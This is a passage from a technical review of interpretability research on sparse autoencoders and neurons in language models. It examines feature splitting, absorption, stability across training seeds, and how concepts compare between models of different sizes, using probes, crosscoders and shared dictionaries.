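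The parity networks also give a hint about duplicated units. Dropout is a training method that switches off randomly chosen units at each step, so a network does better if it doesn't rely on any single unit. In these networks it reduced F by up to half, and it affected the narrow ones most. Bereska and colleagues suggest that the networks represented each feature in several units as a safeguard, which left room for fewer features. They inferred this from F and did not observe the copies directly. If they are right, training can favor duplicated units even when a network has no spare ones.

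### Split concepts and the limits of planted answers

None of these experiments tests split concepts directly. Neither the clauses in Kong and colleagues' task nor the units of the artificial teachers form a hierarchy. Saxe and colleagues used plants and animals, which do form one, but their analysis follows one network through training. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues inserted tasks into the training text of language models of many sizes, but they measured whether the models learned rare tasks, not whether a broad feature divided.

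A direct test of concept splitting would be to train networks of several widths, from several seeds, on data containing a broad category with known subcategories, and check whether the broad detector remains once the finer ones appear. Without such a test, the case for split concepts depends on observations of models whose true features are unknown, and lacks the kind of evidence that the experiments above provide for duplicated units.

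For language models, experiments with known answers are most useful for finding out when a method fails. The SAE with the weak penalty kept producing more features for a network that had only three parity tasks to solve. Plascencia's SAEs reconstructed their artificial data almost perfectly without recovering the features behind it. So neither a growing number of latents nor a good reconstruction is enough to show that an SAE has found a language model's features.

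Success on planted answers is harder to transfer because it depends on what the researcher planted. In Sandbrink and colleagues' experiments, the success rate for the same number of units and inputs ranged from 31% to 65% depending only on how the teacher's units were arranged, and nobody knows which arrangement a language model resembles. The hidden-unit experiments also rely on errors very close to zero, which a model trained on text can't reach because the next word is often unpredictable. A student could in principle learn to imitate a language model's outputs exactly, but Martinelli and colleagues could reach low enough errors only in small networks because of the computation required.

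Expand-and-Cluster recovers a network's units, but even a perfect reconstruction would not necessarily identify the network's features. If the network uses superposition, each unit may still respond to several unrelated features.

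## Language models: dictionaries widened or retrained on the same activations

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers compare SAEs trained with different widths or different seeds. Because the model stays frozen, none of the differences between these SAEs come from changes in the model.

### The first split latents

Bricken and colleagues described feature splitting in a one-layer language model, where they analysed a part with 512 hidden units. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion of its activation vectors. Leask and colleagues cite two examples from that study. One is the base64 latent that split into three more specific ones, and the other is a set of latents for mathematical text in general, which wider SAEs replaced with latents for particular kinds of mathematics. Latents that behaved alike in SAEs of different widths also had similar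 decoder directions, so a researcher can look near a broad latent's direction for the more specific latents that replace it.

A split of this kind does little harm if the narrower latents together cover everything the broad one did. To detect base64 text, one would check three latents instead of one. It is difficult to tell whether the three leave gaps, because that requires reliable labels for the text.

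### First letters and absorption

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied an easily labelled property, the first letter of a token. They mostly used Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model that can name a word's first letter after seeing a couple of examples. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the model's activations, then searched Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for this model, for the latent closest to the probe. The SAEs had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

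For most letters, one or two latents stood out, but no SAE's latents identified letters as well as the probes did. In the sparsest SAEs, the latents were usually right when active but missed many tokens. In the least sparse ones, they activated on most of the right tokens but also on many wrong ones.

Some of the missed tokens came from ordinary splitting. One SAE had a latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L". To count such cases, Chanin and colleagues trained probes on the best one, two, three or more latents for each letter. They recorded a split whenever an extra latent raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03. Adding a second latent raised the score a lot for L but barely for N. Splits were more common in sparser SAEs.

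Other gaps were harder to notice. In an SAE for layer 3, a latent for words starting with S (F1 score 0.81) did not activate on the word "short". A latent specific to "short" activated instead. Its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the S latent's similarity. But it activated about five times as strongly on "short" as the S latent typically did on other S words, so it added a similar amount of the S direction.

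Chanin and colleagues then tested whether the model used this contribution. Zeroing the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for the answer S far more than zeroing any other latent. After they removed the S component from the latent's direction, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect. The "short" latent had therefore absorbed the information about the first letter, as the theory of sparse dictionaries predicts for a feature that always occurs with a more general one.

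Their absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens for a letter divided by the number of that letter's tokens that the probe classifies correctly. A token counts as absorbed if the probe classifies it correctly but all the latents for that letter are inactive on it, removing one particular latent has a clearly larger effect than removing any other, and that latent's direction is at least slightly similar to the probe. The rate was higher in wider SAEs and in sparser ones. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including L1 and TopK SAEs that they trained on other models. Jin and colleagues give an average rate of 19% for Gemma-2-2B SAEs with 65,536 latents and about 100 active per token.

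This is probably an underestimate, because the measure misses cases in which several latents share the absorbed information or the general latent is only weakened. The measure also can't be used in the last third of the model, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it gives its answer, and removing latents at the original word has little effect. Spelling is only one kind of hierarchy, so the rate for topics or meanings could be quite different.

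A test on artificial data supports the explanation. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, each latent matched one feature. When one feature occurred only together with another, the SAE learned an absorbed pair like the dog and labrador latents described earlier. Plascencia's SAEs never learned this solution, but his data had far more features active at once than the average of 0.4 per input in Chanin and colleagues' test.

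### Adding a wide dictionary's latents to a narrow one

Leask and colleagues compared eight SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, each twice as wide as the last, from 768 to 98,304 latents. They inserted latents from a wider SAE into a narrower one and measured the change in reconstruction error, a procedure they call stitching. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the narrower SAE lacked, and they call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the narrower SAE already represented that information and now adds it twice. They call this a reconstruction latent, and it can only replace latents already in the narrower SAE.

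Testing every combination would take too long, so they sorted the latents by their highest cosine similarity to any latent in the narrow SAE. For GPT-2, inserting latents with a similarity below 0.7 tended to lower the error, and inserting those above 0.7 tended to raise it. They chose a threshold of 0.4 for a pair of Gemma SAEs, so the right value depends on the model or the SAEs.

Of the 1,536 latents in the second-narrowest SAE, 657 (43%) had no close counterpart in the narrowest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the narrowest SAE have cosine similarities of only about 0.3. On inputs where this latent is active, the narrowest SAE's error is 0.59 higher than on other inputs, while the wider SAE's error is 0.29 higher. A good part of what a wider dictionary adds is therefore new rather than the result of splitting.

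The reconstruction latents include the splits. Leask and colleagues linked every pair of latents whose similarity exceeded the threshold, then replaced the old latents in each connected group with the new ones all at once. Adding the novel latents increases the number of active latents per token. Swapping the groups reduces it on average, because the wider SAE represents the same information with fewer active latents. Both steps lower the average error. By repeating these steps, they moved gradually from 768 latents to 12,288.

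None of the eight SAEs was wide enough for a complete dictionary. The error fell with each doubling of width, from 2.72 to 1.14, but by less each time. The number of active latents per token stayed between 35 and 44.

Some groups contained a latent from a wider SAE that was similar to several latents from a narrower one, which is the reverse of a split. In Leask and colleagues' example of coloured shapes, a narrow SAE could have three latents for colours and three for shapes, while a wider one could have nine, one for each combination. Each of the nine is more specific than a latent for "blue" or "square", but not simpler.

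To look for such combinations, they trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the 49,152-latent SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, about four of which were active for each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. One for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

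The reliability of these breakdowns is debatable. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. In a test of 1,000 latents, a language model read the descriptions of a latent's parts and picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time. Guessing would give 20%, but the four wrong options were random latents, so knowing the general topic was often enough to pick the right one. A comparison with ordinary SAEs provides stronger support. The meta-SAE's directions closely resembled those of an SAE with 3,072 latents trained directly on GPT-2's activations, and replacing them with the most similar directions from an ordinary SAE made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

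Absorption would also produce these breakdowns. If an "Einstein" latent has absorbed "scientist", its direction contains the scientist direction, and a meta-SAE can find it. A wide dictionary's latents are therefore often not atomic, but this doesn't settle whether GPT-2 itself handles Einstein as a combination of simpler features or as something in its own right. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a canonical dictionary, and advise researchers to try several widths and choose the one that suits their task.

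### Training that keeps the general latent

If the sparsity penalty causes absorption, a different training objective might prevent it. Bussmann and colleagues designed the Matryoshka SAE, in which nested parts of the dictionary have to reconstruct the activations without the rest. Jin and colleagues trained a version with 65,536 latents. Its first 2,048 latents had to reconstruct the activations by themselves, as did the first 8,192, 16,384 and 32,768. If the first 2,048 include a latent for the first letter S but none for "short", and the S latent does not activate on "short", the smallest dictionary loses the information about the first letter and its error rises. Training therefore favors keeping the S latent active on "short".

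Jin and colleagues' own method, C²R, adds the batch penalty, which is usually higher for absorption than for separate latents. This penalty would push unrelated features to merge if it were applied to every pair of latents. They therefore apply it only to each latent and its nearest neighbour, and weight it by the square of the pair's cosine similarity, so it has no effect on perpendicular latents. Removing either restriction reduced absorption further but made reconstruction much worse.

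They compared these methods on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with five seeds per method. The baseline was Batch TopK, which limits the average number of active latents per token across a batch instead of the number for each token. OrtSAE, by Korznikov and colleagues, penalizes similar decoder directions. The reconstruction score measures how well the model's predictions are preserved when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the model's activations. A score of 1 means the predictions are unchanged.

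| SAE | Absorption rate | Latents per letter | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch TopK | 19.1% | 1.10 | 0.962 |
| OrtSAE | 8.2% | 1.06 | 0.962 |
| C²R | 6.6% | 1.04 | 0.963 |
| Matryoshka | 3.6% | 1.07 | 0.960 |

Matryoshka SAEs have a lower absorption rate than C²R in Jin and colleagues' results, although the paper says that C²R consistently has the best rate across seeds. C²R greatly reduces absorption without any loss in reconstruction. Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct slightly less well in this comparison, which some researchers may find acceptable.

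The evidence on splitting is much weaker. An average of 1.10 latents per letter means two or three extra latents across the alphabet, and 1.04 means one. The difference between Batch TopK and C²R is smaller than the stated uncertainty in the Batch TopK figure. First letters rarely split in any of these SAEs, so they are a poor test of whether a method prevents splitting.

The absorption rate fell by up to four-fifths while the model stayed the same, which confirms that much of the absorption comes from how SAEs are trained. These results don't show that every general latent should be kept. Chanin and colleagues had shown that, for first letters, the model relies on a general S direction even for "short", but the same may not hold for every broad topic. Jin and colleagues also acknowledge that C²R may suppress distinct features whose directions happen to be similar.

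### Matching latents across seeds

Retraining an SAE at the same width gives latents no reason to split, but it still produces a different dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs that differed only in their random seed. According to the summary in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026), the SAEs for the language model Llama 3 8B shared only about 30% of their latents.

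Any such figure depends on how the researchers match latents, because two SAEs list their latents in unrelated orders. Paulo and Belrose paired them one-to-one using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the pairing with the greatest total similarity. The more similar the paired latents are, the better the two dictionaries agree. Another method needs less computation. It matches each latent to the most similar one in the other SAE, so two latents may have the same match. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* because it shows which individual latents reappear. The two methods agreed on about 98% of the matched latents, so the choice made little difference in their case.

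They counted two latents as the same if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, the threshold Leask and colleagues used, which allows an angle of up to 46°. Chance matches are still very unlikely, because two random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04. Lim and colleagues, who used the same threshold, checked this by randomly rotating one of their dictionaries, which preserves the angles within it, and found that no latent then had a match.

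The threshold is less strict about separating related latents. In the earlier example, a "labrador" latent that has absorbed "dog" points along the sum of two perpendicular directions, so its cosine similarity with a plain "dog" latent is 1/√2, or 0.707. If one SAE has this labrador latent and another has only a dog latent, the labrador latent would count as having reappeared in the second SAE. The comparison can therefore miss a difference in splitting.

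### How many latents reappear

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 small, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active per token. For each latent in one SAE, they calculated the share of the other 95 that contained a match. This share averaged about 75%, but relatively few latents were close to the average. The researchers call a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% of latents were stable and about 10% were unstable.

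The type of SAE and the number of active latents both made a large difference. In the table, explained variance is the share of the variation in GPT-2's activations that the SAE reproduces.

| SAE | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
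| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

Paulo and Belrose had likewise found that TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than SAEs with an L1 penalty, and were less consistent when more latents were active. The L1 penalty also made reconstruction worse here. Longer training reduced the unstable share of the TopK dictionary, but that share levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens.

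Lim and colleagues trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70m, using three seeds for each setting. After a billion tokens, 64% of latents were stable with k = 64 active latents per token, 56% with k = 128 and only 3% with k = 256. At k = 256, 69% of the latents never fired, but only about 16% of the rest were stable, so inactive latents explain only part of the drop. The activation vectors have 512 dimensions, so k = 256 allows one active latent for every two dimensions. When the sparsity constraint is this weak, many different sets of directions may reconstruct the activations about equally well.

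These percentages can't be compared directly with those for GPT-2. Lim and colleagues call a latent stable if it has a match in both of the other seeds. A latent with an 80% chance of reappearing would pass that test 64% of the time, but Gerasimov and colleagues would not count it as stable. Both groups also trained every SAE on the same data in the same order, varying only the initial weights between seeds. Agreement might be lower if the data order changed too.

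### What the unstable latents contribute

If unstable latents were important to the model, a description based on one SAE would be badly incomplete. Gerasimov and colleagues tested their importance by setting randomly chosen latents to zero. Unstable latents fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, which more than makes up for the difference in frequency. Even so, removing the unstable latents barely reduced the explained variance and made GPT-2's predictions only modestly worse, while removing the stable ones did much more damage. However, the stable latents include more that activate strongly, and the test does not fully adjust for this.

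The two groups also respond to different things. A language model wrote a short explanation of each latent from examples of text that activated it. Explanations of unstable latents often referred to spelling, such as words beginning with "Tro" or "wr". Explanations of stable latents more often described things like the phrase "so as to" or reflexive pronouns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of explanations for unstable latents and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%. Using only the explanations, GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups with 88% accuracy in a test with 100 latents.

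A latent can have a good explanation without being reproducible, though. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, stable latents largely disappeared, but many of the remaining latents still received explanations that predicted their activity well.

Unstable latents are more than noise, however. The researchers measured how many dimensions the decoder directions of a set of latents effectively occupy, using an entropy formula like the one Bereska and colleagues applied to latent activity. Unstable latents occupied about 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for the same number of stable latents. The main directions among one SAE's unstable latents also accounted well for the unstable latents of other SAEs. The SAEs therefore seem to cover roughly the same region of activation space with different latents.

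Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. The directions of twenty features all lay in a single plane, while the other eighty were not restricted in this way. TopK SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the eighty almost perfectly. Latents for the twenty in the plane reappeared across seeds only about 25% of the time, although the SAEs agreed on the plane more than expected by chance. Many other sets of directions in that plane would describe the same points.

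Different choices of direction within the plane can't fully explain the 25%, if the matching threshold was again 0.7. At that threshold, a direction in a plane matches a quarter of all possible directions. If another SAE had five randomly oriented latents in the plane, a latent would find a match among them about 77% of the time. So either each SAE had very few latents in the plane, or its latents mixed in other directions. Extending the explanation to GPT-2 is a larger step still, from a plane to a region of about 500 dimensions. Gerasimov and colleagues say the artificial data show that a shared subspace can produce unstable latents, but they don't claim that it accounts for all of them.

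Agreement between seeds can also help build a better dictionary. The researchers pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and started a new SAE from the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed GPT-2's activations about as well as an ordinary SAE, with far fewer unstable latents. An SAE started from the latents that reappeared least often did worse than one started from random weights. During this training, however, some reproducible latents moved to less reproducible directions, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction.

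### Whether split latents are the unstable ones

If the latents that appear when a dictionary is widened were also the ones that change with the seed, a researcher could retrain an SAE a few times and discard the arbitrary splits. Testing this requires labelling each latent in a wide SAE as split or not, then checking whether it reappears in wide SAEs trained with other seeds. None of the studies above did both for the same latents, but several of their results are relevant.

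Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 latents on nine layers from three language models. Between the narrowest and widest SAEs, the stable share fell in seven of the nine layers, sometimes by very little. The unstable share rose in five layers and fell in four. The largest rise was in layer 7 of Pythia-160M, from 6% to 47%. In layer 4 of GPT-2, the unstable share fell from 22% to 9%.

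In every layer, the wider dictionary had more than twice as many stable latents. In layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, the stable share fell from 68% to 51%, but the number of stable latents rose from about 11,000 to 33,000. Many of the latents that a wider dictionary adds are therefore reproducible, but these counts don't distinguish splits from latents that carry new information.

Lim and colleagues looked for properties of a single SAE that predict which of its latents will reappear when it is retrained with a different seed. The best predictor was "neighbor crowding", a latent's average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Given one stable and one unstable latent, crowding identified the stable one 82% of the time, compared with 61% for firing frequency. Crowded latents were more likely to reappear, although Lim and colleagues had expected every seed to find the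 isolated directions and to arrange the crowded ones differently.

Latents that split from the same parent should be crowded, because each keeps part of the parent's direction. If so, many split latents may be more stable than average. A crowded latent could match a sibling in the other SAE instead of its true counterpart, so Lim and colleagues compared the tokens on which matched latents fire. The median correlation was 0.90 for matched latents, and even higher for the most crowded ones, but close to zero between a latent and its second-best match. Crowding is only a proxy for splitting, since latents can have similar directions without replacing a broader one.

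This result is compatible with the finding that unstable latents share a smaller region. The GPT-2 SAE had about 1,600 unstable latents in a region of roughly 500 dimensions, which leaves plenty of room for them to be far apart.

Sparsity's opposite effects on splitting and seed dependence also suggest that they are different problems. Chanin and colleagues found more splitting and absorption in sparser SAEs, whereas TopK SAEs with fewer active latents agreed better across seeds. Making an SAE sparser to get reproducible latents may therefore also increase absorption.

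Some unstable latents could still be arbitrary splits. Latents for word beginnings such as "Tro" are narrow, rarely active and related to spelling, much like the latent for "short" that took over part of the S latent's role. An SAE might need some latents of this kind, but different sets of word fragments might work about equally well.

Agreement between seeds does not rule out absorption. The L1 SAEs trained on GPT-2 had almost no unstable latents, yet Chanin and colleagues found absorption in L1 SAEs trained on other models. If a general latent that fails to fire on some of its cases gives a lower loss than one that fires on all of them, training will tend to produce such gaps from any starting point. For example, a latent for words that start with S could be silent on "short" in every SAE a researcher trains.

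## Language models: the same concepts in models of different sizes

Activations change with the size of the language model, so comparing models of different sizes requires holding something else fixed. Gurnee and colleagues used the same labels for seven Pythia models, which share a design and were trained on the same text. They asked how many hidden units each model needs to recognise a given property of a text.

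### Sparse probes on seven models

The labels fall into ten collections and cover more than 100 yes-or-no questions. Some questions concern a whole document, such as the language of a speech in the European Parliament or the programming language of a file. Others concern one token, such as its part of speech or whether it is capitalised. Still others concern compound words such as "social security", the markup in scientific papers, and facts about people, such as their occupation.

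For each question, Gurnee and colleagues ran labelled text through a model and recorded the activations of the hidden units in one layer. They picked the units whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples and trained a linear classifier on those units' activations. They kept the units with the largest weights, retrained the classifier, and repeated this, reducing the number of units, k, from 256 to 1. For every k, they measured the F1 score on new text and reported the best layer's score. If one unit does almost as well as 256, the model may have a unit dedicated to that property.

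On average, larger models needed fewer units, but this varied by collection. Programming languages and facts about people needed fewer units as the models grew, while parts of speech and compound words needed about the same number at every size. For some of the simplest properties of the text, the smallest models seemed to need the fewest units.

The scores of the best single units were also mixed. Some properties had a good unit only in the larger models. For many, the score stayed level or went up and down without a clear pattern. Where larger models needed more units, Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a broad unit had split into narrower ones, and they use the unit for capitals to illustrate how this could happen.

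The study measured the score, and splitting is one explanation for it. Suppose that half of all capitalised tokens are abbreviations, 30% are constants in code and 20% are words capitalised for emphasis. In a model with a separate unit for each, the best single unit flags only capitalised tokens but finds just half of them, so its F1 score is 0.67. With all three units, the score is 1. A model could also produce these two scores without splitting, by spreading one broad feature over three units that also respond to unrelated things.

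Activation patterns can help to distinguish these explanations. Narrow units that each represent part of a concept are active on different inputs, whereas units that jointly represent one feature are active together. Gurnee and colleagues found units that each responded to the names of athletes from one sport, and only one of them was active for any given athlete. Most of these units turned out to respond to almost any token about their sport, and the hockey unit was apparently a unit for Canada. Joint activity doesn't always mean superposition, though, because a model could recognise living female footballers from three separate units, one for being alive, one for being female and one for football.

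In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, they also found a unit that fires on most verbs but not on passive ones, and another that fires on all passive verbs and some neighbouring words. This looks like a split concept, but to show that it is one, they would have to find a unit for verbs in general in a smaller model and connect it to these two.

They proposed a test of this kind, predicting the activity of a broad unit from the sum of a few narrower ones, but did not run it. No later study seems to have run it either, although one may exist. The main evidence that named concepts split as models get larger is therefore indirect, consisting of scores that splitting would explain.

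### Matching by activity

The proposed test requires matching particular units across models. Separately trained models share no axes, so researchers match units by correlating their activations on the same text. Models from different families divide text into different tokens, so some studies use only models with the same tokenizer, while others compare activations at points where both models have read exactly the same text.

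Correlation is not well suited to detecting splits. Suppose a broad unit in a small model is active on 1% of tokens, and a narrow unit in a large model is active on a share s of those tokens and nowhere else. If both are simply on or off, their correlation is about √s:

| Share of the broad unit's tokens that the narrow unit covers | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.71 |
| 1/3 | 0.58 |
| 1/10 | 0.31 |
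| 1/100 | 0.10 |

With a threshold of 0.5, a unit that covers only a third of the capitals would count as a match for the capitals unit, and the split would go unnoticed. A stricter threshold of 0.8 would reject all three narrow units in the earlier example, and "capitals" would seem to have disappeared. To detect the split, a researcher has to compare the broad unit with the narrow ones as a group.

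Whether two units can be told apart also depends on the text sampled. If the sample contains no shouting in capitals, a unit that responds to all uses of capitals would look identical to one that responds to every use except shouting.

### Neurons that recur at each size

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) looked for neurons that recur in models trained from different seeds. It classified 4.16% of neurons as universal in GPT-2 small, 1.23% in GPT-2 medium and 1.26% in Pythia-160M. Size can't fully explain these differences, because Pythia-160M is close in size to GPT-2 small. The share of universal neurons might still fall as models grow, a question the paper left open.

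Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, examined a much wider range, from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters. They took models of similar size from two families at a time, chosen from Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen-2.5, and ran both on about 10 million tokens. Two units matched if each had its highest correlation with the other. Such units are called Rosetta neurons, and their number grew roughly as

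(number of units in the model)^α, with α between 0.5 and 0.7

A model with ten times as many units therefore has only about three to five times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share of all units falls by half or more. Networks with random weights produced very few matches and showed no trend.

Rosetta neurons also became more specialised as the Pythia models grew. Dravid and colleagues collected the 20 passages that activated each one most strongly and sorted them by type of text. Relative to their share of the text, code and mathematics made up more of these passages in larger models, while general prose and conversation made up less. Units without a match showed no such shift. All the Pythia models had trained on the same mixture and amount of text, so the larger ones had not simply seen more code.

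This is the best evidence that the units of larger models are more specialised on the whole, but it describes populations of units rather than individual ones. Suppose a small model has 80 general Rosetta neurons and 20 for code, and a large one has 600 general ones and 400 for code. The share for code has doubled, but the large model may still have every general unit in the small one. Dravid and colleagues matched models of similar size with each other, so they did not trace any unit from a small model to a large one.

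One example suggests that broad and narrow units can exist in the same model. A Rosetta neuron in Pythia-6.9B responded to JavaScript selectively enough to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection in several programming languages with an F1 score of 0.98. An unmatched unit in the same model responded to JavaScript, web programming and related languages. It scored only 0.09, barely better than the 0.06 for random selection.

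Their theoretical model also gives no reason to expect broad units to disappear. It has a fixed list of features that compete for clean representation in single units, and any feature with a clean unit at one size has an even cleaner one at the next. But because the list is fixed, the model excludes splitting by assumption.

### A separate SAE for each model

Most units respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also compare SAE latents. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) compares latents between models of different sizes, such as Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, or Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The SAEs had 32,768 latents for each Pythia model and 16,384 for each Gemma model.

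They paired each latent with the latent in the other model whose activity correlated most with its own. They discarded latents that respond mainly to punctuation or spaces, and pairs in which the tokens that most activated each latent had no word in common. They also discarded cases in which several latents of one model had the same best match in the other. Typically about 20% of the pairs remained.

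The remaining latents were arranged similarly in the two models. Lan and colleagues measured this with a score called SVCCA, which is calculated by finding linear combinations that make two sets of decoder directions agree and averaging the resulting correlations. Rotating either set does not change the score. For the middle layers of the two Gemma-2 models, the score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when they paired latents at random. A second score, which is based on the distances between latents, was 0.195, compared with almost zero for random pairing.

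Latents for particular topics also corresponded. Between middle layers of the two Pythia models, 126 pairs of calendar latents scored 0.65, compared with 0.07 for shuffled pairs, and 24 pairs of emotion latents scored 0.83, compared with 0.15. This comes close to following named concepts from one model size to another, but it can't show whether the concepts divided into finer ones, because one-to-one pairing always gives both models the same number of calendar latents. If three latents in the larger model had replaced one in the smaller, all three would probably have had the same best match, and the procedure would have removed them.

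Some of the remaining pairs may also be splits that look like matches. The minimum correlation was 0.1, which a latent can reach even if it fires on only about a hundredth of the tokens its partner fires on. For the Gemma models, the correlations were computed on 22,500 tokens, and a latent that fires on one token in 10,000 would be active only about twice in that sample.

Differences can also come from the SAEs rather than the models. If a latent for one model has no counterpart in another, the cause may be the seed, since Paulo and Belrose found large differences even between SAEs for the same model. SAE quality also matters. When Lan and colleagues used their own SAEs, trained on 100 million tokens, only 2–4% of pairs passed their filters, compared with 20–30% for public SAEs trained on about 8 billion.

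A wider dictionary can also make a concept look more finely divided even when the model hasn't changed. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that broad latents that disappear as an SAE gets wider can come back when it gets wider still. If a researcher finds a latent for capitals in a small model but only narrower ones in a large model, the large model may have lost the broad feature, or the broad latent may be missing only at the SAE width used.

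Giving both SAEs the same width does not solve this. The activation vectors they reconstruct have 2,304 dimensions in Gemma-2-2B and 3,584 in Gemma-2-9B. With 16,384 latents each, the smaller model gets about seven latents per dimension and the larger one fewer than five. If the larger model has more features, its SAE is relatively narrow and may merge features that are distinct in the model. Increasing the width in proportion to the model might instead split features that are the same in both models. The right ratio is unknown because nobody knows how many features either model has.

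### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder avoids the difference between two separately trained dictionaries by using one dictionary for both models. In the notation used earlier for SAEs, with h₁ and h₂ as the two models' activation vectors on the same text, it computes

z = σ(E₁h₁ + E₂h₂ + e)

ĥ₁ = D₁z + d₁ and ĥ₂ = D₂z + d₂

*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) gives this form for any number of models. With two models, both contribute to a single list of latent activities z, but each has its own decoder, so their activation vectors can have different lengths. Every latent has one direction in each model. Training penalizes long decoder directions, so if a latent isn't useful for one model, its direction in that model should shrink towards zero. Researchers compare the lengths of a latent's two directions to decide whether it is shared or belongs to one model.

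The method works best when the models are closely related, such as a model before and after further training. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) applied it to a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, and a dense model, both trained separately from scratch. The paper concludes that when two models' activations differ substantially, the standard training objective overestimates how much the models share. Comparisons between models of different sizes may well have this problem.

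A split concept could also pass for a shared one. Suppose a small model uses one direction v for all capitals, while a large model uses u₁ for abbreviations, u₂ for constants and u₃ for shouting. The crosscoder can rebuild both with three latents:

| Latent | Direction in the small model | Direction in the large model |
|---|---|---|
| Abbreviations | v | u₁ |
| Constants | v | u₂ |
| Shouting | v | u₃ |

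Only one latent is active per token, so sparsity favours this solution. All three latents have full-length directions in both models, so a comparison of lengths would classify them as shared, although the small model doesn't distinguish between them. Researchers can see the difference only by checking the angles between the latents' directions within each model.

Crosscoder studies have so far mostly examined differences other than size. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) follows features through a language model's training by comparing versions saved at different stages. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The models in the second pair differ in size, but also in developer and design, so any difference found between them could have several causes.

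In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary for four models from different families, all with about a billion parameters. Each model has its own encoder and decoder. Half of the time during training, all four models jointly determine which latents are active, with equal influence. The other half of the time, one model chosen at random determines the active latents for all four, so that the dictionary also works when only one model is available.

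When each model selected its own latents, the shared dictionary explained an average of 80.3% of the variance in activations, compared with 83.1% for separate SAEs. A crosscoder explained only 57.4%, mainly because it explained just 23.3% for one model, Gemma-3. The correlation in a latent's activity across models was 1.8 times as high for shared latents as for latents matched between separate SAEs.

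Ognev and colleagues can also add another model by training only a new encoder and decoder, without changing the dictionary. A researcher could add small and large models from one family this way and see which latents each uses. The result would need careful interpretation, because the training rewards the models for using the same latents. A dictionary trained only on small models might also lack latents for distinctions that a large model adds.

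### Coarse and fine distinctions

Other studies compare how well models of different sizes separate coarse and fine categories, without looking for individual units or latents. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) reports the results that most resemble refinement. In larger models, the representations of different tokens and of different parts of speech overlapped more, but those of different two-word sequences overlapped less. The author interprets this to mean that larger models form cleaner clusters for the same token in different contexts. Refinement would also make finer categories more distinct and coarser ones less distinct. But greater overlap doesn't necessarily mean that a coarse category has vanished, and the measure doesn't show whether any particular representation divided.

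*One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) examines how similarly models represent sentences with the same meaning, in English and in Serbian written in the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. In models of up to 27 billion parameters, the similarity between paraphrases fell slightly with size, and the similarity between unrelated sentences fell more. The paper suggests that larger models may have finer features, which respond to small differences between paraphrases. This hypothesis concerns average similarities, which would also both fall if representations became less similar in general.

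Broad patterns can also stay the same across model sizes. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) compares which SAE latents are active on 300 sentences in Gemma-3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. At all three sizes, overlap related to script was greater than overlap related to language, and overlap related to meaning was well above chance.

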